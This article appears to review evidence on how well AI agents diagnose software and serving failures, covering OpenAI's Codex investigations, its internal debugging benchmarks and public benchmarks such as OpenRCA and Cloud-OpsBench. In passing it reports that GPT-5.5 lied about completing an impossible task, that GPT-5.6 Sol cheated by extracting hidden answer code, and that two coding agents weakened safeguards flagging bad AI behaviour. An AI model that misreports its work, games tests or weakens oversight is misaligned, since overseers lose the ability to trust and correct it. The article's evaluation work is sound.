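GPT-5.3-Codex also helped a researcher measure how much more work it did per turn than its predecessor. The model wrote text patterns to estimate how often it asked for clarification, how users reacted and how far each task had progressed. It then ran them over all the session logs and reported its conclusion. OpenAI says users were happier and the model made more progress per turn. Text patterns take little compute and are easy for a person to inspect, but they can miss sarcasm and would not detect the dissatisfaction of a user who gave up without complaining.

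The announcement is decent evidence that OpenAI's engineers found Codex useful for diagnosis, but very weak evidence of how often Codex was right, particularly since OpenAI published it to promote the model.

### The 2025 investigation of Codex

Three months earlier, OpenAI had published a much fuller account of one investigation, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025). The Codex team investigated growing complaints that the product had got worse around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on September 15. Neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics showed an obvious problem.

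The team first expanded the feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had served it, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. It also removed over 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on or off, and began removing 80 more. Sixty independent on/off flags allow more than a billion billion combinations, so a fault that depends on two or three of them can be very hard to reproduce. A small group then spent the working week proposing explanations and testing them one at a time.

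| Finding | Main evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Some older hardware gave slightly worse results | Evaluations on each type of hardware, with some support from data on user retention | Removed the hardware |
| Repeatedly summarizing a long conversation reduced accuracy | Evaluations | Avoided summaries of summaries and warned users |
| The model sometimes deleted and re-created a file after a failed edit | User reports | Planned limits on risky edits and better training |
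| The model retried slow tasks with longer and longer time limits | Feedback sessions | Planned better training |
| A sampling bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence | User reports that matched the bug | Prepared a fix |

The sampling bug was in code that restricts which tokens the model may choose, so that its output fits a required format. The bug pushed the model into sequences unlike those it was trained on. Tibo estimates that it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. At that rate, a tester would have to examine about 1,200 random sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which helps explain why the team hadn't noticed it in their own use.

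The team also reviewed more than 100 changes to the Responses API, the software that turns Codex's requests into tokens and the model's tokens back into a usable reply. It then compared the raw tokens from versions released months apart and found two extra newline characters around the description of the tools. After further analysis, the team concluded that these did not affect performance. They would not necessarily have lowered the cache hit rate either, because requests that all contain the same two characters still match one another. The low cache rate the team found was for authentication, not prompts, and added as much as 50 milliseconds to a request.

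Tibo found no single large fault that could explain a steady decline. He attributed the complaints to the smaller faults together with changes in how people used Codex, including more frequent summarizing. He wrote that the work "would not have been possible without Codex", which helped redesign features, add measurements to obscure parts of the stack, run evaluations and analyse data. But the explanations seem to have come mainly from the engineers. By February, OpenAI was crediting Codex with identifying bugs and tracing causes. This suggests a bigger role, although some of the difference may be in how OpenAI described it.

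OpenAI moved all its employees to the setup customers used for the investigation. This avoided the problem Anthropic had in 2026, when internal experiments hid a bug from the people looking for it. But it probably meant that the Codex helping with the investigation was running on the stack being investigated. If repeated summaries were making Codex less accurate for customers, they could also have made it less accurate during a long debugging session.

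In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, an outside developer, says the investigation also missed at least one fault. Fitch traces it to a security change that first shipped in version 0.43.0 on October 1, 2025. The change ran before the main program started and could give the commands that Codex launched different environment variables (settings that programs inherit) from those in the user's shell. Fitch says the affected software fell back to another way of working, with no obvious error message. The fault appeared only in release builds on machines with certain configurations.

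OpenAI's evaluations covered every version from 0.40 onwards, including the affected release. They probably missed the fault because the test machines lacked the configuration needed to expose it. More evaluations on the same machines would not have found it, whether a person or Codex ran them. The fault remained until Fitch reported it on January 8, 2026, with a cause, a way to reproduce it and benchmarks. It cannot have started the complaints, which began in mid-September, and the number of users it affected is unclear.

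### Fewer requests for human help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some evidence of how the company's researchers were using agents for troubleshooting by September 2026. Staff reported that agents were very good at fixing problems with research infrastructure. Attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours several teams held to help researchers with their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. New posts per day also fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where researchers were posting these requests instead.

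The decline is more striking because experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, so researchers were doing more work that might go wrong. Without agents' help, requests for support would probably have increased.

Still, the drop in posts is evidence that researchers were asking agents instead of people, and only indirect evidence that the agents gave correct answers. A researcher whose job still crashes after the agent's fix will eventually ask a colleague, so fewer posts about crashes would suggest that the agents' fixes worked. But when a failure is silent, a researcher may accept a plausible but wrong explanation and never ask anyone else. Better documentation or more reliable infrastructure could also have reduced the number of posts. Much of this troubleshooting concerned experiments and training, which are outside the deployment stack, so the agents may not do as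 well on faults in the serving layer.

OpenAI also used a classification from Epoch AI, a research group, to sort the work it gave to agents. In January, writing research and infrastructure code used the most tokens. By August, that category had grown further, and token use for technical help and monitoring runs had also increased notably. Token counts show where researchers used agents, but a failed diagnosis can use as many tokens as a successful one.

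### How an AI classifier judged success

OpenAI estimated how often agents succeeded between January and July using what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI system that examines each session and judges the outcome. OpenAI grouped tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person and found that success rates generally rose in several of these groups.

The analysis covered only tasks for which OpenAI could find a ground-truth outcome. It left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, and its graph omitted points with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. If 500 of 1,000 sessions succeeded, 300 failed and 200 were uncertain, the published success rate would be 500 out of 800, or 62.5%. The true rate could be from 50% to 70%, depending on how many of the uncertain sessions succeeded.

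Diagnosis is especially likely to produce uncertain outcomes. A finished program can be tested, but an explanation for a slow server may go untested if the server recovers by itself. Leaving such cases out of the success rate is reasonable, because guessing their outcomes would add noise, but it makes the rate least informative about the cases where engineers most need to know whether to believe an agent.

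The classifier can also make mistakes. If it mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures, a true success rate of 80% will appear as 74%, and a true rate of 20% will appear as 26%. Random mistakes like these make strong and weak performance look more alike than they are. It would be worse if the classifier tended to accept convincing but wrong explanations, because that would raise the score for the errors people find hardest to spot.

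Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. An intervention might be trivial, such as telling the agent to continue, but in a diagnosis a single remark like "check whether the router changed" can supply most of the answer.

### The November figures

OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18, estimated how often agents succeeded without any human intervention, a stricter standard than overall success. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI updated its method for this comparison, so these numbers do not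 continue the series from September.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, which can greatly change the average success rate. For example, suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, all of which would take a person two to four hours. If the share of easy tasks rises from 26% to 72%, the agent's overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%, even though the agent has not improved.

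The effect can also go the other way, because researchers who trust an agent more may give it harder work. OpenAI had found in September that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length should remove some of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Only a very large shift towards easy work would double the success rate without any improvement in the agents, so at least part of the gain probably comes from better agents.

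EconoTimes also reports that between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without intervention in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving.

Neither number measures diagnosis, because an agent can notice that a training run has slowed without knowing why, and can know why a server is slow without being able to write faster software for it. OpenAI tests diagnosis more directly, with debugging problems built from its own past bugs.

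The 79% is also hard to interpret, because most checks on a healthy training run should find nothing wrong. If 10 out of 100 checks involve a real problem, an agent that always reports a healthy run will be right 90 times and miss every problem. To judge a monitor, engineers need separate figures for the problems it misses and the false alarms it raises.

The 25% excludes any complex inference coding task that an agent completed after a person stepped in. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) counts these tasks as failures in its summary line, which puts the failure rate at 75%. But an engineer who corrects one mistake and ends up with working code may still have saved several hours.

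Agents that struggle to write serving code can still help in an incident, because engineers can often restore service without changing code. If the fix is to roll back yesterday's release, an agent that correctly identifies that release as the cause has done the difficult part. The low score matters more when a lasting repair needs new serving code, because an engineer may have to write much of it or check it closely.

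Anthropic has published its own measure, but it is not comparable with OpenAI's. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. In one example from Anthropic, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Asking first seems wise even when the diagnosis is right, because two of OpenAI's internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

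## OpenAI's debugging tests built from its own past bugs

OpenAI's success rates for daily use depend on an AI classifier's judgment and leave out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Testing on old bugs avoids both problems because engineers already know the answers. OpenAI has built two such tests from bugs in its own research and engineering. It publishes the results in system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that accompany its new models.

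### Twenty problems that delayed OpenAI

The older test is OpenAI-Proof Q&A, or OPQA. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes it as 20 research and engineering problems, each of which delayed a major project by at least a day. Some influenced the outcome of large training runs and launches. The test is called "OpenAI-Proof" because each problem took a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve. The problems included unexpected drops in performance, strange measurements during training and subtle mistakes in code.

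For each problem, the model had to identify and explain the cause, working in an isolated computing environment with access to the code and the files left over from the original runs. OpenAI graded the explanations by pass@1, the rate at which a single attempt succeeds. This measure suits diagnosis because an engineer who receives a dozen different explanations still has to work out which one is right. A model with an 8.33% chance of success per attempt would be right at least once in 12 independent attempts about 65% of the time, but most of its explanations would be wrong.

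GPT-5.2-Codex had the highest score in OpenAI's March 2026 card, 8.33%, ahead of the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. In April, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 compared three models, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex came first with 5.8%. The reported score of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 fits that ranking, but the card's text gives no figure to confirm it.

New models therefore did worse than older ones at two launches in a row, but the differences are tiny. On a 20-problem test, 8.33% is about 1.7 problems and 5.8% is about 1.2, and a difference of half a problem is no reason to think the models were getting worse at diagnosis. Neither score is a whole number of problems, so OpenAI probably averaged several attempts at each problem or gave partial credit. Six pass-or-fail attempts per problem would produce both scores, with 10 and 7 successes out of 120, although OpenAI does not report how many attempts it used.

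### Problems without a solution

OpenAI retired the test in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that some of the problems turned out to be "not solvable under test conditions", which made the results harder to interpret. It does not say how many were unsolvable, or why. One plausible reason is missing evidence, because the model had only the files in its environment, while the original team could run another experiment, inspect a machine or ask whoever had changed the code.

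The published scores understate what the models could do because some problems were unsolvable, but probably not by enough to make the results good. If 5 of the 20 problems were impossible, the highest achievable score would be 75%, and GPT-5.2-Codex's 8.33% would amount to 11% of the solvable problems. That share would be 17% with 10 impossible problems and 33% with 15. The model would have solved most of the solvable problems only if nearly all the problems were impossible. OpenAI also cautions that its evaluations give a lower bound, since better prompting, longer runs or different tools might have produced higher scores.

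An unsolvable problem can still be useful in a test if the grader rewards the model for recognizing that the evidence is insufficient, because engineers in a real incident need to know when an investigator is guessing. OpenAI does not describe giving credit for this, and other results in its cards suggest that models can be bad at it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave several models an impossible programming task. GPT-5.5 lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Diagnosis is a different task, but this result gives engineers some reason to ask for evidence when GPT-5.5 confidently explains a failure.

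### Forty-one research bugs

The successor is the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, which first appeared alongside OPQA in the GPT-5.5 card. It uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI research experiments that took experienced researchers hours to days to debug. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of progress in AI research ability, because much of it is searching through large amounts of information and does not require building new infrastructure.

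The evaluation also includes six auditing tasks, in which the model has to rediscover misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developers' intentions) or a bad training environment that OpenAI's researchers had found in a real experiment. The model gets no hint about what to look for, so these tasks are closer to detection than to ordinary debugging, where someone has already noticed a symptom. They are also closer to Anthropic's position early in the Claude Code investigation.

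The table gives the scores that OpenAI states in words for both tests.

| Test | Card | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPQA | March 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex, the highest | 8.33% |
| OPQA | April 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, the highest of three | 5.8% |
| Research debugging | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 50.5% (median) |
| Research debugging | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | "Meaningfully" above GPT-5.5 |
| Research debugging | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 78.05% |

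GPT-5.5 did not significantly improve on GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper Terra both did, but OpenAI's card for them shows the results only as charts of performance at different levels of reasoning effort. Any single score for Sol would therefore depend on the level chosen.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's combined index of self-improvement tests. Sol's score on the debugging tests can't be worked out from that figure, because the index also covers other work, such as optimizing low-level code and running machine learning experiments. The gain in debugging could have been larger or smaller than 16.2 points.

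The latest of these scores comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI says Astra is still below its "indicative threshold" for High capability in AI self-improvement, a level it defined in earlier cards as equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer. The text does not give the threshold as a number.

The definition of success is also a little unclear, because OpenAI does not say whether Astra's 78.05% includes partial answers. OpenAI describes the evaluation as measuring whether models can "find and resolve" bugs, but in a separate analysis of GPT-5.5 it counted any help that would unblock the user, including a partial explanation of the cause or the fix. Even by that generous standard, GPT-5.5 was less reliable on bugs that would have taken a researcher longer. Partial help is valuable to a researcher who can fill in the rest, but it is much less safe as the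 basis for an agent to change a system by itself.

### How precise the score is

Astra's score of 78.05% matches 32 successes out of 41, to two decimal places. No whole number of successes out of 47 gives that score, so the six auditing tasks are probably among the 41 bugs or scored separately. If they are among the 41, the overall score doesn't show how Astra did on them, because its nine failures could include all six or none.

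If Astra tried each bug once, the uncertainty is large. A standard way to calculate it is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate (0.7805), n is the number of bugs (41) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 63% to 88%, which is the plausible range for Astra's true success rate if these 41 bugs were a random sample of similar ones.

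One more solved bug would have raised the score to 80.5%. If the threshold were 80% or 85%, the test could not show with any confidence that Astra's real ability was below it. OpenAI uses the result alongside several other evaluations, which is sensible given the small sample.

OpenAI does not say how many attempts it averaged. Getting 64 successes from two attempts at each bug, or 96 from three, would also give 78.05%. The earlier score for GPT-5.5 cannot come from a single pass-or-fail attempt at each bug, because it falls between the scores for 20 successes (48.8%) and 21 (51.2%). OpenAI must have used repeated attempts, partial credit or some other way of combining scores, at least for that model.

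Repeating the attempts might not narrow the interval much. If Astra tried each bug ten times, always solving the same 32 and always failing the other nine, the extra runs would show that its performance on these bugs was stable, but there would still be only 41 bugs from which to estimate its performance on others. If instead every attempt at every bug had the same independent 78% chance of success, 410 attempts would narrow the interval to about 74% to 82%. Real bugs differ in difficulty, so the interval's actual width would be somewhere between these two cases.

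Forty-one bugs are still enough to show a big improvement. GPT-5.5's score corresponds to about 21 bugs, 11 fewer than Astra's. If, for example, Astra solved 15 bugs that GPT-5.5 missed and missed 4 that GPT-5.5 solved, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. If OpenAI scored both models the same way, the improvement between April and September is probably real.

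### Why the two tests do not form one trend

If all of these scores were plotted on one line, OpenAI's models would appear to go from 8.33% in March to 78.05% in September, but much of that rise would come from replacing the test.

OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on both tests and published the results in the same card. The model scored below 5.8% on OPQA and 50.5% on the research bugs. Because the model was the same, the difference of more than 44 points has to come from the problems, the test conditions or the grading. OPQA contained impossible problems, and every problem in it had taken a team more than a day. The newer research-bug evaluation includes bugs that one researcher might have solved in an afternoon.

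Scores are best compared within the newer evaluation, where they rose from 50.5% to 78.05%. That is a large gain in about five months, but far less than ninefold. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, saw "incremental but clear jumps" for GPT-5.6 across OpenAI's self-improvement tests and complained that the goalposts kept moving. OpenAI had good reason to replace a test that included impossible problems. But the record for its hardest diagnostic problems now stops in April, and no published result shows how Sol or Astra would do on the solvable ones.

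### What a test of solved bugs leaves out

OpenAI can build a test from a past bug only if it knows what caused the bug. This excludes bugs that nobody solved and faults that nobody noticed. The remaining bugs had enough evidence for somebody to explain them, so they are probably easier to diagnose than the full range of failures.

A test built only from explained faults can greatly overstate a model's accuracy. Suppose a company has 100 serious faults in a year and eventually explains 70 of them. If a model can diagnose 78% of the explained faults but only 20% of the others, it will correctly diagnose about 61 of the 100, but it will still score 78% on the test. The company could not easily discover the difference, because it has no answers for the other 30 to check the model's diagnoses against.

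The score could also understate a model's success rate across a normal week of debugging. OpenAI chose bugs that had taken hours or days, so it left out the typing errors and missing files that researchers fix in minutes. The score is best understood as performance on hard but solvable bugs.

Even a carefully prepared answer key can be wrong, because a symptom may disappear for reasons unrelated to the accepted fix. A model that found the true cause would then be marked wrong. OpenAI does not say how it verified the original explanations.

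The person who prepares an old bug for a test also knows which evidence matters, and so tends to include the log that revealed the cause and leave out thousands that did not. In a new incident, the important log may be among millions of lines, or may not exist because nobody thought to record it. The experience with OPQA might encourage engineers to remove every problem with missing evidence, which would make the test fairer to the model but less like a real incident.

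OpenAI does not describe any cases with several simultaneous faults. Such faults caused much of the confusion at Anthropic in both 2025 and 2026. If a model had an independent 78% chance of finding each of three faults, it would find all three slightly less than half the time. In practice the odds could be worse, because one fault can hide the symptoms of another. The evaluation also appears to include no healthy experiments, so it does not measure false alarms.

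Finally, a company's records usually contain the solution to a bug it has already solved. The repair may be in the code history and the explanation in a message or later comment. If OpenAI did not remove all of these, a model could score well by finding the answer instead of working it out. Looking up the answer is legitimate in real work when a fault recurs, but it would not help with a new fault.

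METR, a research organization that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated that Sol could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if it counted as success. OpenAI uses an AI judge to look for cheating in one of its other self-improvement tests, but does not mention any such check for the debugging evaluation. But the 41 bugs are private, so a model is unlikely to have learned the answers from the public internet.

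### From research bugs to serving faults

The bugs in the newer evaluation come from research experiments, not the deployment stack. OpenAI has not published a list of them, so outsiders can compare debugging in the two settings only by the general kinds of work involved.

The deployment failures most like these research bugs are silent faults in code. A research bug often produces a disappointing number without stopping the program, and the researcher has to search a large codebase for the cause. The vLLM error that lowered Gemma 3's accuracy was similar, as was the idle-session bug in Claude Code, which Opus 4.7 could find by reading the code. A model that does well on research bugs would probably help with these faults too, especially if engineers could give it a version without the fault for comparison.

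The tests are a much weaker match for faults that depend on traffic, timing or particular machines. A researcher can usually rerun a failed experiment with the same code and data, but it is much harder to recreate the mix of requests that filled a server's KV cache, or the outdated queue measurements that made a router choose that server. Diagnosing the timeouts and crashes common in Microsoft's incidents often requires measurements from many machines at once.

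Time also matters more in serving. An agent that takes five hours to find a bug that would have taken a researcher two days has done very well, but during an outage, engineers would probably have restored the service another way long before it finished. OpenAI does not report how long its models took on the 41 bugs, or how quickly they reached a first useful hypothesis.

OpenAI also presumably ran its debugging tests on models that were working normally, so the scores do not measure how well a model would diagnose a fault in the stack it was running on.

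## Independent tests of AI agents on cloud and GPU failures

OpenAI's debugging tests are private, so outsiders cannot try other companies' models on them. Other researchers have built public tests, mostly from failures in microservices, small programs that call one another over a network and together make up an application. An online shop might have separate services for the cart, stock and payments. The outer parts of a deployment stack work similarly, with gateways and routers passing requests along. But ordinary microservices rarely use accelerators, so these tests cover little of what happens inside the serving layer.

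### How researchers build a test

Researchers usually start with a healthy application, send it simulated traffic and inject a known fault, such as a wrong port number or a slow network link. They record the resulting logs, metrics and traces. An AI agent then gets a description of the symptom and access to this data, and a program compares the agent's answer with the injected fault. The injected fault is a more reliable answer key than a postmortem, which may be wrong about the cause.

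An injected fault does not always cause a failure. Kubernetes, the software many companies use to run programs across groups of machines, may restart the affected program elsewhere. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used three AI agents to create faults and check their effects. One planned each fault, another restored the system and carried out the plan, and a third checked that the fault was active and had produced the intended symptom. The team allowed up to three corrections per plan and rejected 46 of the 800 plans, leaving 754 cases covering 57 types of fault.

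Researchers also have to decide how to give the agent evidence. A fixed set of files is easy to reuse, but it doesn't test whether an agent can choose which part of a running system to examine next. A live system tests this, but the same fault may be mild in one run and severe in another, which makes agents hard to compare. Wang and colleagues ran 12 diagnostic tools on each broken system in advance and stored the results, an average of 599 per case for the smaller application and 1,708 for the larger. An agent can choose any tool and target, and every agent investigates the same incident. But it cannot try a fix to see what happens, as engineers often do.

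### From 11% on OpenRCA to 87% on newer cases

OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark, has 335 failure cases and 68 gigabytes of logs, metrics and traces. The best model at the time solved about 11% of the cases, even with a specialized agent, according to *Beyond Microservices* (Scheinert, Becker and colleagues, 2026).

That result is now mainly of historical interest, but OpenRCA is still a strict test. According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026), the agent receives about 2 gigabytes of data covering the half-hour in which the failure occurred. Depending on the case, it has to name the faulty component, the reason for the fault and the time it began, to within 60 seconds. A case counts as solved only if every requested item is right.

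The highest published scores listed for OpenRCA's three datasets come from RCAFlow, a system that runs on the older DeepSeek-V3 model. These scores depend heavily on a file of rules for recognizing particular faults.

| RCAFlow | Bank | Market | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| With its knowledge base | 40.4% | 34.5% | 47.1% |
| Without it | 12.5% | 10.1% | 15.7% |

Gopal and Krishnan tested the value of such knowledge more directly. They gave an agent the correct answers to past failures on one copy of the Market system and had it report the evidence for each answer. They then turned these reports into general rules and gave the rules to GPT-5.2 for failures on a second copy. GPT-5.2 solved 28 of 78 cases with these rules, compared with 11 without any rules. It solved 15 with rules that a model had written from only the names of the faults and metrics. A company with good records of its own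 incidents could probably get a similar benefit, at least for faults that resemble earlier ones.

Telling the model how to investigate was less useful. GPT-5.2 solved 11 cases when Gopal and Krishnan's prompt included a fixed five-step procedure, and 22 when it included no rules. The difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons, so it could be due to chance, but a larger comparison with newer models found a difference in the same direction.

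*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 90 cases selected from eight public datasets, including OpenRCA and its successor. The models investigated through the Codex harness, through database queries, or by reading a prepared package of evidence in a single call. The table shows the share of cases in which the model's first choice was a faulty component.

| Model | Codex | Database queries | Single call |
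|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 68.5% | 60.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Not run | 71.1% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.6% | 78.9% | 75.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.0% | 84.1% | 74.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.7% | Not run | 82.2% |

Five published agents with partly fixed procedures averaged between 16% and 53% on the three smaller models. Statistical methods that use no language model scored between 6% and 39%, and random guessing scored 5.5%.

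A fixed procedure can miss the cause of a failure. In one case, a configuration fault cut off a shop's inventory service from its cart service. Inventory reported no errors because it was receiving no requests, while the cart's error rate rose sharply. The agent FoA followed a procedure that didn't include reading the logs, and it identified the cart as the cause. NSigma, a statistical method that looks for unusually high measurements, ranked inventory's collapsing request count second to last out of 373. GPT-6 Luna used database queries to find 1,291 log lines in which inventory refused the cart's connections, then confirmed that inventory's traffic had stopped.

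Stronger models were also more consistent. Luna solved about a third of the cases in only one or two of its three attempts, compared with 7% to 8% for Sol. A different answer when an engineer reruns Luna is therefore a useful warning. Sol's mistakes are harder to catch this way because it missed roughly 7% to 14% of the cases in all three attempts.

The 11% and 87% scores come from different tests, so the rise between them does not directly measure progress. Bi and colleagues scored only whether a model named the right component, so an answer could count as correct even if it was wrong about what had happened there. They also excluded cases with several faults and cases in which they could find no evidence of the fault, which made the test easier than a real incident. They did not test Anthropic's Fable and Opus models or Google's Argon because of cost, so the only Claude result is for the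 small Haiku 5.5.

### How well models did on Cloud-OpsBench

Cloud-OpsBench requires an agent to identify both the faulty component and the type of fault. An agent's "joint accuracy" is the share of cases in which it gets both right. The 754 cases come from two demonstration applications: OnlineBoutique, an online shop with 11 services, and TrainTicket, a railway booking system with 41.

Wang and colleagues tested eleven models, with at most 20 steps per case. Mean joint accuracy was 0.59 on OnlineBoutique and 0.49 on TrainTicket. The table shows five of the models, including the best on each measure.

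| Model | OnlineBoutique | TrainTicket | Hard faults on TrainTicket |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.29 |

GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy faults on TrainTicket and 89% of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones. The easy faults often leave a direct clue, such as an event saying that Kubernetes could not download a program. The hard ones on TrainTicket are performance problems, such as network delays, in which slowness spreads from one service to the next and every service can look healthy. A slow serving stack is hard to diagnose for much the same reasons.

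Models also tended to blame the service that reported an error. For example, when TrainTicket's shared database failed, some blamed the booking services whose logs contained the database errors. Claude's tendency to mistake a cache fault for a shortage of capacity is similar, because the symptom appears on the overloaded servers.

These scores are probably out of date for the best models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are both from 2025, and Wang and colleagues did not test any of the frontier models released in late 2026. Bi and colleagues' results suggest that newer models would name the right component more often, but don't show whether they would gather enough evidence to support the answer.

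### A right answer and a supported answer

An agent can name the right cause without having established it. To measure this, Wang and colleagues drew up an evidence graph for each case, listing the facts an investigator needs and the different ways to establish them. Agents can use any tools that reveal those facts, and extra steps don't reduce their credit for completeness.

Consider a fault in OnlineBoutique's shipping service. Kubernetes decides which programs should receive a service's traffic by matching labels. The service was looking for programs labelled "shipping_service", but the program's label was "shippingservice", without the underscore, so no traffic got through. A complete investigation of this kind of fault satisfies

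M₁ AND [M₄ OR (M₂ AND M₃)]

where M₁ is the fact that the service has no programs to send traffic to, M₂ is the label it is looking for, M₃ is the label the program actually has, and M₄ is a configuration file that shows both labels.

In one run, the agent established M₁ and M₂ and correctly reported a mismatch, so it got full marks for accuracy. But its evidence was incomplete because it never looked at the program's label. For partial credit, the benchmark averages the parts joined by AND and takes the best of the alternatives joined by OR. The bracket scores 0.5 because the agent found one of the two labels, and the whole investigation scores (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

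The missing fact matters because a service can also have nowhere to send traffic when its programs have crashed. The stray underscore made a mismatch likely, but an engineer would still have had to look up the correct label to fix it.

GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of all OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4% of TrainTicket cases. Its joint accuracy was 0.68 on both, so nearly half of its correct answers lacked full support. This could be harmless if the agent were just as accurate without complete evidence as with it, and both rates can be calculated from the published figures.

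| Model and application | Right when evidence was complete | Right when evidence was incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OnlineBoutique | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-5, TrainTicket | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B, OnlineBoutique | 61% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B, TrainTicket | 54% | 6% |

Part of the gap probably arises because some cases are easier both to solve and to document. Even so, an engineer who receives a diagnosis from GPT-5 has good reason to check whether the model saw the faulty setting or line of code, which is possible even though a new incident has no evidence graph. The small Qwen model's diagnoses need closer checking, because it often collected all the evidence it needed and still gave the wrong answer.

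To check whether their graphs were too strict, Wang and colleagues read 100 correct but incomplete investigations from three models. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to its source. In 22, the agent had guessed while the evidence was still ambiguous. In the other 5, it had established the cause by a valid route that the graph did not include.

The test makes guessing easier because it gives agents lists of the possible components and fault types, which engineers in a real incident don't have. In one case, a service's response time rose from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds with no relevant errors in its log. The agent correctly chose "artificial delay" without opening the source code, which contained an instruction to sleep for three seconds.

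OpenRCA 2.0 also checks the reasoning behind an answer, and its developers found that many correct answers lacked proper grounding, according to *DataTrace* (2026). The harness seems to make a large difference. With GLM-5.1 limited to 50 tool calls, switching from a basic agent loop to Codex raised joint accuracy on TrainTicket from 0.55 to 0.67. The share of investigations with complete evidence rose from 38% to 81%, while token use rose by 58%. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that agents stop too early, and engineers can partly correct this without a better model.

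### Reasoning failures that go with wrong answers

Some agents fail because they reason badly about evidence they already have. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate this problem by simplifying the rest of the task. They turned the raw data into a list of alerts and gave the models a map of the dependencies between the system's parts. The models had to propose three explanations for each failure, ranked by likelihood. In some runs they had to answer in a single response, while in others they could use simple tools, either one step at a time or according to a plan.

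The experiment tested six models on 300 failures from two datasets, one of them OpenRCA's Market data, in 48,000 runs. The models were all older and openly available, with between 3 billion and 104 billion parameters. The best model's first answer gave the right location and type of fault in 31% of runs on the easier dataset, but only 3.5% on the Market data. These scores are weak evidence about current frontier models. The experiment's more lasting contribution is a list of 16 reasoning failures, grouped into three classes.

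| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Procedural | Repeating steps without progress; keeping a belief that later evidence contradicts; treating an imagined tool result as real |
| Specific to RCA | Blaming the component that reports a symptom; misreading a metric; choosing evidence arbitrarily |
| General | Inventing evidence; getting the order of events wrong; settling on one explanation too early |

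GPT-5 labelled the failures in 3,073 runs, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 30. Four failures were most clearly linked to wrong answers: settling on one explanation too early, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and holding on to a belief despite contrary evidence. Correct answers were at least 45% less likely in runs with any one of these failures. For example, a model that was right in 40% of runs without the failure would be right in at most 22% of runs with it.

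The link does not prove that the agent's failure caused the wrong answer, because a difficult case could lead to both. But an engineer can spot repetition or an ignored contradiction in an agent's record without knowing the correct diagnosis, so these are still useful warning signs.

Oddly, runs with weak evidence had more correct answers. Riddell and colleagues think this happened because the task required three explanations even when a model had only one good one. A run could therefore contain a correct first choice and two poorly supported extras. Engineers who ask an agent for exactly three causes may get the same padding.

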